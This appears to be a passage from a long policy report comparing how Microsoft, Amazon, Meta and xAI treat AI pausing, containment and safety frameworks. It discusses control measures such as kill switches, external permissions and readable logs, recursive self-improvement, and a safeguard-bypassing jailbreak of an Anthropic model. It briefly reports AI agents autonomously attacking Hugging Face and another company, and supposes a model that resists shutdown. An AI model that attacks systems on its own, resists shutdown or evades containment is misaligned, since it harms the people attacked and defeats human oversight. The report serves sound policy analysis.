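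Microsoft is frank about such gaps. It calls the Code a "north star", not a guarantee, and acknowledges that written objectives can't ensure alignment by themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* notes. It also asked the public several questions, including, "perhaps most importantly of all", how to "continue to accelerate progress" while keeping the necessary safety constraints, as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. That is an odd question to rank first one day after Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing. "Progress" could mean the faster spread of AI's benefits, which he had asked for, but its most natural reading includes better models.

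The Code contains many duties to stop, but they fall on the models. None of the provisions that Help Net Security, ITPro or NDTV Profit describes would oblige Microsoft to stop training a model. Suppose that in 2027 Microsoft finds that a new model resists being shut down once in every thousand attempts. The model has broken the Code. Microsoft might train it again, delay it, or release it with extra monitoring, and none of the reported provisions settles which. (Microsoft deals with dangerous capabilities in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.)

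### A limit on capability, or a description of use?

If humanist superintelligence limits how capable Microsoft's models may become, Microsoft has already adopted a form of restraint, and joining a coordinated slowdown would be a fairly small step. But Microsoft can build as fast as anyone if the term only describes the models' intended uses.

There is some evidence that deliberate pacing includes a limit on what Microsoft will build. Suleyman favours specialised systems over one that can do everything. In the Code, Microsoft rejects a race towards an unrestricted, all-purpose superintelligence if it would undermine human control, and accepts that this may mean giving up some capability, generality or autonomy.

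But it is hard to find a model that the limit would rule out. Suleyman's own examples of humanist superintelligence include a companion for everyone that helps people learn, act and be productive, which is a very general job. He also expects AI to help with new materials, batteries and fusion power. Even the medical example is less narrow than it looks, because MAI-DxO is a program that coordinates other AI models to work through a case. The program is specialised, but the models it coordinates can be general, so Microsoft could use the same models for another subject by writing a different program.

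The products don't look very narrow either. Microsoft AI advertises MAI-Thinking-1 on its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) web page as built for complex problems, with "competitive reasoning" and top results on a software engineering test. Suleyman describes his team's mission as building the "safest, most capable systems" that keep humans in control. Safety and capability will sometimes conflict. He has said that safety should take priority, but neither he nor the Code, as reported, gives a level of capability at which Microsoft would hold back.

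The limit on autonomy is more definite, since a model that ignores a shutdown command has plainly broken the rules. But it may not slow development much. A model could design AI systems better than any human researcher and still satisfy the Human Control Requirements, as long as it stopped whenever anyone told it to, kept readable records and took on only the work it was given. Microsoft's researchers could ask it to design its successor, then ask the successor to do the same, and both models would be acting within their authorised scope. People would be directing this loop of recursive self-improvement, but it could still run very quickly. The rule on readable communication might slow it somewhat if people insisted on reading everything, but the Code also allows automated monitoring.

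Humanist superintelligence is therefore mainly a rule about AI autonomy and a description of how the AI will be used. Microsoft says it will give up some capability to keep control, and it may mean it. But until the company gives an example of a model it could build but wouldn't, outsiders can't distinguish this commitment from a preference for well-behaved products.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

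Suleyman agrees with Amodei on much, but not on whether AI systems might be conscious. Anthropic calls itself "deeply uncertain" whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status in its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Amodei has said that Anthropic remains open to the possibility that its models are conscious, and InfoCom reports that Suleyman called this kind of speculation extremely dangerous. Microsoft states in its draft Code that its own models "are not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights.

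His objection is about control as much as philosophy. If developers teach a system to think it has interests, it may start to defend those interests. Microsoft argues that training models to imitate consciousness makes them harder to contain, control and align. In an essay that Business Today's *Stop AI development if…* reported in November, Suleyman warned that digital minds pursuing their own desires might harm people simply by competing with them for energy, computing power and money.

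This seems plausible, and it would be reckless to train a model to plead for its life. But Anthropic has said only that it doesn't know whether Claude is conscious, and Microsoft concedes that the science is "far from settled". If there is a real chance that a model can suffer, a company that trains its models never to mention feelings could be hiding a serious wrong from itself. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that an AI system can become dangerous without believing it has rights, so even if Suleyman is right about this risk, a company could avoid it and still lose control of its AI.

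In the same essay, he wrote that if consciousness began to emerge during training, he would want "everyone to stop AI development" until developers had found a way to remove it. This is the broadest stopping condition anyone at Microsoft has offered. He wrote that he had seen no evidence of consciousness in AI, and that anyone who found some should disclose it at once so that society could decide what to do.

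The word "everyone" makes this a call for a coordinated stop, with no exception for a company that is behind. But the stop would be hard to trigger. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, and under the Code, Microsoft's models aren't supposed to report having experiences, which is one possible sign of it. Suleyman could fairly answer that such reports are poor evidence because models learn to talk about feelings from human writing. He would then need some other evidence, and he doesn't say what could convince him.

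### Nadella's emergency brake

On 10 October Nadella published a long post titled "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era". An insider risk is someone inside an organisation, such as an employee with a password, who could do damage because they are trusted. Nadella thinks companies should treat AI models the same way. "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start," he wrote, and compared this to an emergency brake (The Indian Express, *Satya Nadella’s AI safety plan*, 2026).

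The emergency brake Nadella described lets an authorised person pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. It would not stop Microsoft, or anyone else, from training a more powerful model. Some headlines were misleading, such as Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), which could easily give the impression that he wanted to stop the development of advanced AI.

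It is still a useful idea, and most of the post is about making such a brake work. Nadella wants companies to keep the controls outside the model, so that the model can't change its own permissions. He wants every meaningful action to leave a record that people can read and the model can't alter. He also wants different models to check one another's work, as Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* explains. But he warns that putting one opaque model inside another opaque system doesn't automatically produce good oversight. The records matter because someone has to notice a problem before they can use the brake. If an agent takes one action a second and nobody notices a problem for ten minutes, it will have taken 600 actions by then.

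This is Suleyman's argument for containment applied to Microsoft's customers. Suleyman supported the post and compared containing superintelligence to safety measures in aviation, medicine and nuclear materials. In those industries a regulator can ground an aircraft or keep a drug off the market, so the comparison supports giving regulators the power to block AI systems, as well as good engineering. According to 72news.ru's *Директор Microsoft Сулейман призвал остановить разработку неуправляемого ИИ* (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also called in October for stricter regulation of AI.

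In his post, Nadella doesn't propose regulation or announce any Microsoft product or policy, as The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* points out. He asks the industry to agree on containment standards but doesn't say who would write or enforce them.

He ends by arguing that the most trustworthy system will be the one that lets people "trust the model the least", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Call For Kill Switch* (2026). If such a system were possible, there would be less need for pacing, because companies could safely use models that nobody had properly aligned, as long as the controls around them held. In September Nadella had welcomed pacing because it would give researchers time to get alignment right. The two posts are compatible, since a careful company would want both alignment and reliable controls, but the later one gives readers who dislike delay a respectable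 reason not to slow down.

### Who could order a halt

Suleyman gave his clearest statement on stopping at the start of December, just after Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model. According to 72news.ru, which relayed an Axios report, he argued that if developers can't keep AI systems under control, they shouldn't build them and should stop completely, because the purpose of the work is to improve people's wellbeing. He also wanted slower development and more restrictions on models. He had told Bloomberg something similar in December 2025 about systems that could escape their developers' control.

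Amodei has accepted nearly the same condition for Anthropic. How strict Suleyman's condition is depends on who has to prove what. If developers must show that they can control a system before they build it, the condition is very strict, because Suleyman said in 2025 that nobody could give that assurance about an open-ended superintelligence. If critics must show that developers can't control it, work will usually continue, because the proof may arrive only after something has gone wrong. Suleyman hasn't said which he means. Even under the strict version, Microsoft could keep building, because he says it is working on a different and more controllable "humanist" kind of superintelligence. Whether Microsoft stopped would then depend on whether its own staff still judged a particular model to be humanist.

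Suleyman has given a clearer condition for stopping than Nadella has, but he has less power to order a stop. As head of Microsoft AI, he could presumably stop the training of an MAI model. Nadella could overrule him, or order a halt that Suleyman opposed. Only Nadella could decide what Microsoft does with the models it sells for other companies, including OpenAI's.

Nadella and Suleyman agree that people must stay in control of AI and that developers should contain it from the start. Suleyman worries most about a system that nobody can control, while Nadella gives at least as much attention to the danger that a few companies will control it. This difference would matter if the leading labs proposed a pause to Microsoft. Judging by his stated views, Suleyman would ask whether the pause made the technology safer. Nadella would probably ask that too, but he would also want to know who had written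 the terms and whether Microsoft's customers could keep training their own models.

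## Why does Amazon ask for safeguards but not a slowdown?

Unlike Zuckerberg, Musk and Nadella, Andy Jassy does not seem to have answered Amodei himself. A spokesperson replied for Amazon, and Jassy's own remarks on AI in 2026 are nearly all about customers, costs and data centres. But in June he reportedly warned the US government about Anthropic's newest models, the same week the government restricted them. His warning is the best clue to what he would do about a danger he took seriously.

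### The statement of 17 September

Amazon said nothing about Amodei's essay for four days. By then the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had backed a more measured approach, and the heads of Meta and Nvidia had distanced themselves from it. Amazon gave its view in reply to a question from Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards*.

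"We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety," the spokesperson said, adding that developers should release models when they are "ready and safe to use", which takes "rigorous testing and strong safeguards". A spokesperson emailed Bloomberg a similar statement, and Asianet Newsable's *AI Security Debate* names him as Tom Parnell. 凤凰网's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report, says he added that AI is already valuable to customers, so getting this right is very important. These reports don't attribute the statement to Jassy, though he presumably accepts it as company policy.

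Amazon didn't call for a slowdown. It also didn't say which tests a model should pass, who should judge the results, or whether it would join the safety work the other companies had just agreed to do. Asianet Newsable reports that Amazon wants "mandatory protections", but in the quoted remarks Amazon said only that the industry would work through the right protections "in partnership with government", which could mean a law or a voluntary code.

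"There are risks if that doesn't happen collectively," the Amazon spokesperson said, but it is unclear what "that" refers to. Reuters took it to mean progress in developing AI. In 凤凰网's version, the sentence comes right after the one about testing and safeguards, so "that" more naturally means releasing models only when they are safe. If so, Amazon thinks it isn't enough for one company to be careful, because its competitors might not be. A day or two earlier, Zuckerberg had argued nearly the opposite, that each lab could take its own steps. Amazon is closer to Amodei on this point. Both want companies to share a standard for releasing models, but Amodei also wants them to share a limit on speed.

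Like the peer review Musk proposed, a strict release standard may barely slow development. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and tests each one for two months before releasing it. Customers get every model two months late, but they still get a new one every four months, and the developer can use each model for its own research during testing. Testing would slow progress only if it took longer with each generation or if the developer had to stop training until the tests were finished, and Amazon asked for neither.

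### What Jassy has said himself

In his annual letter to shareholders on 9 April 2026, Jassy wrote that AI is not over-hyped or in a bubble, and that it will reinvent every customer experience. The newsletter The Daily Upside quotes him calling it a "once-in-a-lifetime opportunity". Amazon describes the AI boom as a "land rush" in a summary of the letter on its website.

In a letter to shareholders, Amazon CEO Andy Jassy defended a plan to spend about $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly to meet demand for AI. Investors had disliked the plan when Amazon announced it in February, and Jassy assured them that he was not acting "on a hunch". Shopifreaks' *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy defends $200B in 2026 capex in shareholder letter* (2026) reported that customers had already committed to a large share of the new capacity and that some still couldn't get as much computing power as they needed.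 Amazon has to pay for land, power, buildings and chips before it can earn anything from them. Jassy reminded shareholders that Amazon had been through this cycle before with its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and "liked the results", according to TechRadar's *'AI is a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity'*.

In the letter, Jassy asks shareholders to be patient about $200 billion in spending. He has no reason to discuss a slowdown there, so the letter reveals little about what he thinks of the risks. It does show how much of Amazon's money depends on demand continuing to grow.

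In September he told an audience at Harvard Business School that "there is not one tool to rule the world" and predicted that six to eight models would end up competing (Harvard Gazette's *Dumbest question is the one you never ask, says Amazon CEO*). He argued that customers want a choice and that most sophisticated AI applications already use several models.

This belief removes one of the usual reasons for refusing to pause, Zuckerberg's fear of losing even a short lead. If six to eight companies will share the market, a developer that stops for a few months will probably still be one of them afterward. But Jassy didn't draw that conclusion. Harvard Gazette's account of the talk contains nothing about slowing down, and it mentions safety only as one of the things customers will look for in a model, along with intelligence, cost and control over access. Treating safety as a product feature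 helps the people who buy the model more than the strangers it might harm.

Jassy came closest to discussing catastrophe on 23 October, in an hour-long podcast interview with Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the investment firm a16z, which produces the podcast. Two Chinese publications translated and edited long parts of it, so his exact English words may have been different.

虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026) lists among its highlights the Amazon CEO's view that cybersecurity is the most urgent threat, and that people should focus on it rather than fixate on stranger scenarios in which AI destroys humanity. AI models can find large numbers of software flaws that people have missed. He thinks companies won't withstand future attacks unless AI agents can repair the companies' code and deploy the fixes within minutes.

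Jassy was ranking the dangers by urgency, so putting cyberattacks first doesn't mean he thinks extinction is impossible, or even very unlikely. Amodei also expects the first disaster to be a cyberattack. They differ more about the remedy. Amodei would slow down, while Jassy wants companies to quickly start using AI agents to defend themselves. Jassy's remedy works well against people who use AI to look for flaws, but less well against agents that attack on their own initiative, as OpenAI's did in July, because the defending agents might have the same fault.

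Jassy also brought up China when answering Americans who object to data centres because of the water and electricity they use. 叶, in *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元*, quotes him as saying that the United States and the world have to build them, because otherwise countries like China would take the lead and set the norms. In 虎嗅网's version, he speaks of a great strategic disadvantage without naming China. Neither version shows him using this as an argument against pausing frontier models, though he might well agree with that argument. Building data centres is compatible with a slowdown, since a country could build every one he wants and use them to run existing models while its labs trained new ones more slowly.

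### Superintelligence

Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has said very little about superintelligence. He has not defined it, as Suleyman has, or estimated the chance of catastrophe, as Musk once did. Amazon does have a unit for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. In a staff note about the unit, Jassy put the researcher Pieter Abbeel in charge of its frontier models and wrote that the company would "push the boundaries of what's possible for customers".

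Amazon is trying to build very capable AI, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, hasn't explained in public how capable he thinks it should become, so we can't tell whether he has strong views on the question. In October he said that young people can't run away from AI or "wish it away" (Fore, 2026, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says young people can’t run away from AI*), but he was giving career advice, which shouldn't be read as a theory of superintelligence.

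### The warning about Anthropic's models

Anthropic had warned that one of its models, Mythos, was very good at hacking, and had put off releasing it widely. In the second week of June 2026 it released Fable 5, a public version with extra protection against misuse, but users had access to it for only a few days.

That week, Jassy was among several technology leaders who raised concerns with senior Trump administration officials about security risks in Anthropic's most advanced models. Reuters reported this, citing one unnamed person, in a story carried by The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. According to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's own researchers had found a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) and that Jassy personally told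 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order was an export control and that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

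Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone. The government hadn't told it to do that, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable them for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. It understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguard against using Fable 5 to look for software flaws. It accepted that the method existed, but said people could use it to find only minor flaws and could find similar ones with other public models. Anthropic still said the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, as quoted in EIN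 Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the story. According to Techzine's *Amazon warned government about Anthropic models*, a spokesperson said that governments often ask large cloud providers for security advice and that Amazon doesn't disclose such conversations. So officials may have approached Jassy first.

David Sacks, who advised Trump on technology, said the government acted only after Amodei refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model (Income Magazine, *Amazon şi-a exprimat îngrijorarea faţă de modelele AI ale Anthropic*). He hoped Anthropic would solve the problem quickly so that Fable could return.

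### How much the June episode proves

The evidence doesn't fully support Tech Times' headline, which says Amazon triggered the shutdown. Jassy was one of several people who raised concerns. If Sacks is right, the government then gave Anthropic a chance to deal with the problem, so Jassy's warning may have led to that request, and Anthropic's refusal may have led to the order. Sacks was defending a heavily criticised decision, though, and his account of what Amodei refused may not be neutral. The government itself seems to have chosen to shut out all foreigners, including Anthropic's Canadian and British researchers. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, who studies export controls and generally favours them for advanced AI, called that choice "not well thought-out".

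Nobody has reported what Jassy wanted officials to do. He may have wanted Anthropic to fix the safeguard, or the government to protect its own computers, and the order may have surprised him too.

Still, the episode is some evidence that he takes this sort of danger seriously. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells Claude, so it stood to lose money if the government restricted the model. A chief executive who cared only about those sales would have kept quiet. Amazon also had a selfish reason to speak, because it runs computers for a huge number of companies and would have to deal with the consequences if a hacking tool spread. This selfishness is healthy, and it should make Amazon more willing than most companies to back a restriction on a model that threatens its customers' systems.

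The June episode is much weaker evidence that Amazon would back a pause. It involved a specific, demonstrable flaw in a finished model, and the restriction was supposed to end once Anthropic had fixed it. Amodei's case for pacing rests on problems that researchers haven't yet identified in models that don't yet exist, so nobody can demonstrate them to a minister or know what would count as a fix. The order also restricted who could use two models, and it slowed research only by accident, when it locked out some of Anthropic's staff.

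If people could find the same flaws with other models, as Anthropic argued in its defence, taking Fable 5 away made the world only slightly safer and mainly hurt one company. Rules that apply to every developer would avoid this, which gives Amazon a practical reason to want safeguards to happen "collectively", as it said in its September statement.

### Garman on the emergency brake

Amazon's fullest public argument about AI safety in late 2026 was a blog post published on 23 November by Matt Garman, who runs AWS and oversees much of Amazon's AI development. Six weeks earlier, Nadella had called for an emergency brake on AI models. Garman wrote that drivers depend mainly on steering, suspension and ordinary brakes that engineers have designed to work together, and keep the emergency brake as a last resort (Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*).

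He argues that trust comes from building systems in which "outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them". He says an AI agent should have no more access than the person using it, and often much less. Developers should stress-test their controls and keep watching the model after release. *'Get the foundation right'* (Moore, 2026) presents the post as an attempt to play down fears over AI and a call for companies to use it boldly.

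Garman and Nadella disagree less than the metaphor suggests, since Nadella also wanted controls outside the model and spent most of his post on them. Garman's approach has the same limitation, because restricting an agent's access works only as long as the restrictions hold.

It is unclear whether Garman would ever stop building models. Hindustan Times reports his warning that "hype" about safety can distract leaders from building better, more responsible software, then adds that he said "that might include halting production of new models", even though others release theirs without proper testing. This could mean either that halting is one of the distractions or that responsible work sometimes requires a company to halt while careless rivals carry on. The second would be a striking thing for Amazon's cloud chief to accept. The tone of the rest of the post favours the first reading, but "even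 though" fits the second better, so neither is strong evidence of his position.

### Who sets the pace

The statement, the June warning and Garman's post fit a line of reasoning that leads to safeguards but not a slowdown, although nobody at Amazon has set it out in full. On this view, each model has its own dangers, and its developer should find them by testing, then either protect people against them or hold the model back. The number of models and the pace of their release depend on what customers want to buy, and Amazon's job is to supply enough computing power.

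This is a sensible way to run a cloud business, and it works for many risks. For example, good tests would catch a model that helped people hack banks. It is less useful against dangers that arise before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face, or if models improve faster than people can design tests for them.

Jassy gave Horowitz an example of the second problem. Six engineers, helped by AI, rebuilt the core of Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models, in 76 days. He said the job would once have taken 40 people a year. The rebuild took about one and a quarter person-years instead of 40, or roughly a thirtieth of the labor. Jassy sees this as a productivity gain, but Amodei would probably notice that AI had sped up the construction of a system for running AI. It didn't design a better model, so this isn't recursive self-improvement in the full sense. Product tests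 would not have flagged the speedup, because nothing was wrong with the product.

The idea that demand sets the pace also fits badly with Jassy's account of the market. He said in October that Amazon's capital spending for the year would reach $220 billion and still not meet customer demand. AWS had sold all its capacity for 2026, nearly all for 2027 and much for 2028. When buyers want more than anyone can supply, the pace depends on how fast suppliers build. A lab waiting for chips can train its next model sooner if Amazon finishes a data centre sooner, so when Amazon decides how fast to build, it also helps decide how fast AI advances.

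Amazon also decides who gets its computing capacity. According to 虎嗅网, Horowitz asked Jassy whether he was tempted to take capacity away from older customers and sell it to AI labs, which will pay far more for it. Jassy said he would never do that, because those customers have run their businesses on AWS for up to twenty years and trust it. His reason is commercial, but AI labs still get less computing power from Amazon than they would if it sold to the highest bidder. If Amazon can withhold capacity from the labs to keep its older customers' trust, it could also do so for safety.

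Jassy most wants the technology to become cheaper. He told Horowitz that inference, or running a trained model, still costs about ten times too much for most companies to build it into their main systems. Amazon designs its own chips partly to lower that price. Cheaper inference would help hospitals and shops, and it would spread the benefits of existing models without making them more capable. But at a tenth of the price, a lab could also run ten times as many AI systems doing research for the same money.

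If the labs or the law slowed AI development and demand fell, Amazon could cut its server orders fairly quickly. Jassy explained that it has to start a data centre about two years ahead but orders the servers only a few months before it needs them, and that it wouldn't buy servers for a building it didn't need to fill. By his reasoning, though, Amazon would wait for its customers to ask for less before cutting orders.

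## What do the firms' written rules oblige them to stop?

All four firms have published a safety framework, a document in which the company lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and explains what it will do if one of its models acquires them. Microsoft and Amazon trace theirs to commitments that sixteen AI developers made in May 2024. A framework is better evidence of what a firm would do than a post on X, because outsiders can compare it with the firm's conduct. But each firm writes, interprets and can change its own framework.

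Meta published version 2 of its framework on 7 April 2026, though the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" it cited in October may be a newer version. Microsoft last revised its framework in February 2026, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is the oldest, from February 2025. Amazon promised to revisit it at least once a year but doesn't seem to have published a revision.

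| | Meta | Microsoft | xAI | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 2, 7 April 2026 | February 2026 | 30 June 2026 | February 2025 |
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy; also loss of control and manipulation, but without thresholds so far | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research |
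| What triggers action | The model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe | A "high" or "critical" rating | A risk that xAI doesn't consider "acceptable" | The model reaches a "Critical Capability Threshold" |
| Release | Only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Only with safeguards that reduce the risk to medium or low | Only if the risk is acceptable | Only with appropriate safeguards |
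| Further training | At the critical level, only with validated safeguards | Pauses if Microsoft can't sufficiently mitigate a risk | Only if the risk is acceptable | No duty to stop |
| AI that automates AI research | Tests under loss of control | Levels under advanced autonomy | No specific rule | Threshold at full automation; Amazon must then secure the weights and add safeguards before release |
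| Who decides | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Executive officers or their delegates | Not named | Senior leadership |
| Outside checks | Outside experts "where appropriate" | Qualified third parties, depending on the risk | No duty to use outside safety evaluators | Outside testers, but Amazon judges the results |

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct a model, change it or shut it down.

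### Which firms would have to stop training a model

Microsoft makes the clearest promise. It says "we will pause development and deployment" if it identifies a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, until its safeguards are good enough. The promise has no time limit, so as written, a hard enough problem could delay a model for years. It applies to models Microsoft trains itself, but to other companies' models only if Microsoft retrains them very heavily. If OpenAI built a dangerous model and Microsoft merely sold it through Azure, the promise probably wouldn't apply, though Microsoft has other rules for what it sells.

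Meta used to make a similar promise. Its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* said that if a model reached the critical level and the company couldn't mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". Version 2 changed the label for that level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the label for the next level down, high, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) nevertheless called the new version "more rigorous".

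That description is partly fair. Meta's main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Now it is usually enough that the model could substantially contribute to one, so more models should reach the upper levels. Once a model is rated critical, Meta may continue developing it only after validating safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta says the security needed at this level is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because the people who would normally work on the model couldn't have access to it. Work would therefore have to stop for a while, although Meta no longer uses the word "stop".

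But elsewhere in the same document, Meta states the condition more loosely, as keeping catastrophic risks "within acceptable levels". It also requires tighter security around a critical model only as far as is "commercially practicable". A manager who wanted to keep training could cite either phrase in support.

Meta applied the new rules in July. It wrote in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the high level for both cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta added safeguards, judged that they had reduced the risk enough, and released the model.

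Meta gives an example of how well safeguards must work for biological weapons. A model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers use a typical set of attacks on its safeguards. Up to 60% of requests could therefore still succeed under those attacks. Meta says it may set stricter requirements for more capable models.

xAI will "only proceed with the development" of a model, or release it, if it determines that the risks are acceptable. On its face this is a duty to stop training, but xAI doesn't publish the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Its framework mentions risk tiers and thresholds without listing them. Ten months earlier, in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the company had said it was setting out "quantitative thresholds". According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025),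 every policy that METR studied in 2024 used capability thresholds, so xAI has moved away from common practice. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell when xAI has broken its own rule.

xAI also calls exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative", including one in which a superintelligent system escapes its developers. Less than a month after this framework took effect, Musk told The Economist that people were unlikely to be in control in ten years. If he believes that, his company's rules don't reflect it.

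In its framework, Amazon promises not to deploy a model above a threshold without appropriate safeguards, and to protect the model's weights from unauthorised access. It tests models during training, but a bad result doesn't oblige it to stop, so it could keep training the model and use it internally. The framework covers only models that Amazon develops, and in a report to the OECD, Amazon describes it as how the company classifies risks in its Nova models. It therefore wouldn't restrict the computing power that Amazon supplies for Claude.

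### Rules on AI that does AI research

Amodei worries most about AI systems that speed up AI research, and here the four frameworks differ a great deal.

Meta treats automated research as one way of losing control. In its scenario, AI development accelerates until new capabilities appear faster than the company can test for them. Meta first checks whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. If it can, the company tests whether it can do the research of a senior Meta engineer, or whether AI progress has become much faster. One sign of faster progress would be models reaching top scores on new benchmarks within six months of publication, at least twice within 18 months in each of several fields.

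If a model meets these tests, Meta analyzes it further to decide whether its risk is high or critical. Meta would have to restrict further development only if it rated the risk critical.

Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown, but Meta has the rule that comes closest, among the four firms, to treating speed itself as a danger. In July, Meta still rated Muse Spark 1.1 as moderate or lower for loss of control. But in November, Wang wrote that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. If Meta's own models become that capable, Wang will have to apply this rule.

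Microsoft rates a model "high" if it can do several days' worth of general work on its own, or nearly all coding tasks as well as an expert. It rates a model "critical" if it can "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline" at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Microsoft must further review a model with either rating and add safeguards before releasing it. It is hard to see what those safeguards would be. A filter can stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, but a model that does AI research inside Microsoft is doing what the company wants. If Microsoft concluded that no safeguard was good enough, its promise to pause would apply.

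Amazon's threshold is much higher. A model reaches it only when it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development and deployment of models that pose severe risks. If AI did 90% of the research work and people did the rest, the same staff could do up to ten times as much research, and the model still wouldn't have reached the threshold.

Amazon's remedy also leaves much of the danger unaddressed. The company would have to secure the model's weights and withhold the model from public release until it had appropriate safeguards, but a model that is good at AI research can speed up progress within the company even if it is never released.

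xAI has no specific rule on AI research. It would have to deal with the risk under its general test of acceptability.

### What happens when a rival goes first

None of the four firms has a clause allowing it to drop its safeguards if competitors press ahead, but the way Microsoft and Amazon measure danger can have a similar effect. When rating a model, Microsoft considers how much it adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including "currently available open-weights models". Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks count only the help a model gives beyond publicly available research or tools.

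Suppose a moderately skilled hacker has a 5% chance of breaking into a bank without Microsoft's new model and a 45% chance with it, so the model adds 40 percentage points. If someone then publishes an open model that gives the hacker a 40% chance, Microsoft's model adds only 5 points. Microsoft could then rate its model as much less risky without having made it any safer.

This is reasonable for a single firm, since withholding a model does little good if anyone can download its equivalent. But it lets the least careful developer of open models, which could be Meta, lower the standard for everyone else. If Meta published the weights of a model as capable as Muse Wonder Full, Microsoft and Amazon might be free to release models they would otherwise have held back.

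Meta applies a stricter standard to most of its own decisions. For cyberattacks, it asks whether a model makes an attack much cheaper or quicker than it would be "absent Frontier AI capabilities", so a rival's release doesn't make Meta's model look safer. The one exception is that a model can reach the critical level if it would uniquely enable an attack, and it is hardly unique if a rival's model can do the same. Meta also says it may re-evaluate its safeguards as "industry practices evolve".

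The frameworks don't cover pauses by rivals, so if Anthropic paused because it had found something alarming, none of the four firms would have to pause too. Meta considers reported incidents with other relevant models when it assesses risk, so the news might affect its tests.

### A model that can carry out a cyberattack unaided

Suppose that halfway through training, testers connect a model to a mock company network with ordinary defences. The model breaks in without help, moves from machine to machine and copies the company's secrets, all without setting off an alarm.

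Meta's screening tests would probably have caught this model earlier. The tests are simple hacking puzzles, and a model fails if it solves at least 75% of the puzzles in any category, given ten attempts at each. The screening is sensitive, since a model with only a 13% chance of solving each puzzle on a single attempt would reach 75% over ten independent attempts. After a failed screening, Meta would provisionally rate the model as high and couldn't release it until harder tests were complete.

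Success on the mock network would normally confirm the high rating, and Meta would need safeguards before release but could keep training. If Meta decided that continued development could itself contribute to a catastrophe, for instance because the model might break out during training, the rating would be critical and work would have to stop until the safeguards were ready. During tests, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and one of Meta's own models hacked another company, so critical seems the more sensible rating for a model that can do this much damage. But Wang and his Director of Alignment and Risk would make the choice.

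Microsoft would probably rate the model as high or critical risk, since even an unskilled person could ask it to attack someone. The company would have to secure the model's weights and reduce the risk to medium or low before release. It could continue training the model in the meantime. If its engineers couldn't find adequate safeguards, Microsoft would have to pause training too, which is roughly what Suleyman says developers should do with systems they can't control. Microsoft's draft Code of Conduct wouldn't add a duty to stop.

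xAI would have to decide whether the risk was acceptable. One option in its framework is to give the full model only to trusted partners and government agencies. xAI could do that, call the remaining risk acceptable and carry on. This would keep the model away from most criminals, but it wouldn't help if the model attacked someone on its own during training.

Amazon would first have to determine whether the model had reached the company's threshold, which is the ability to enable a moderately skilled person to discover new, valuable security flaws and automate their use. If the model had broken in through well-known flaws, it might not meet that threshold. If it did, Amazon would have to protect the model's weights and couldn't release it publicly without safeguards, but could continue training it.

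### Who decides, and who can check

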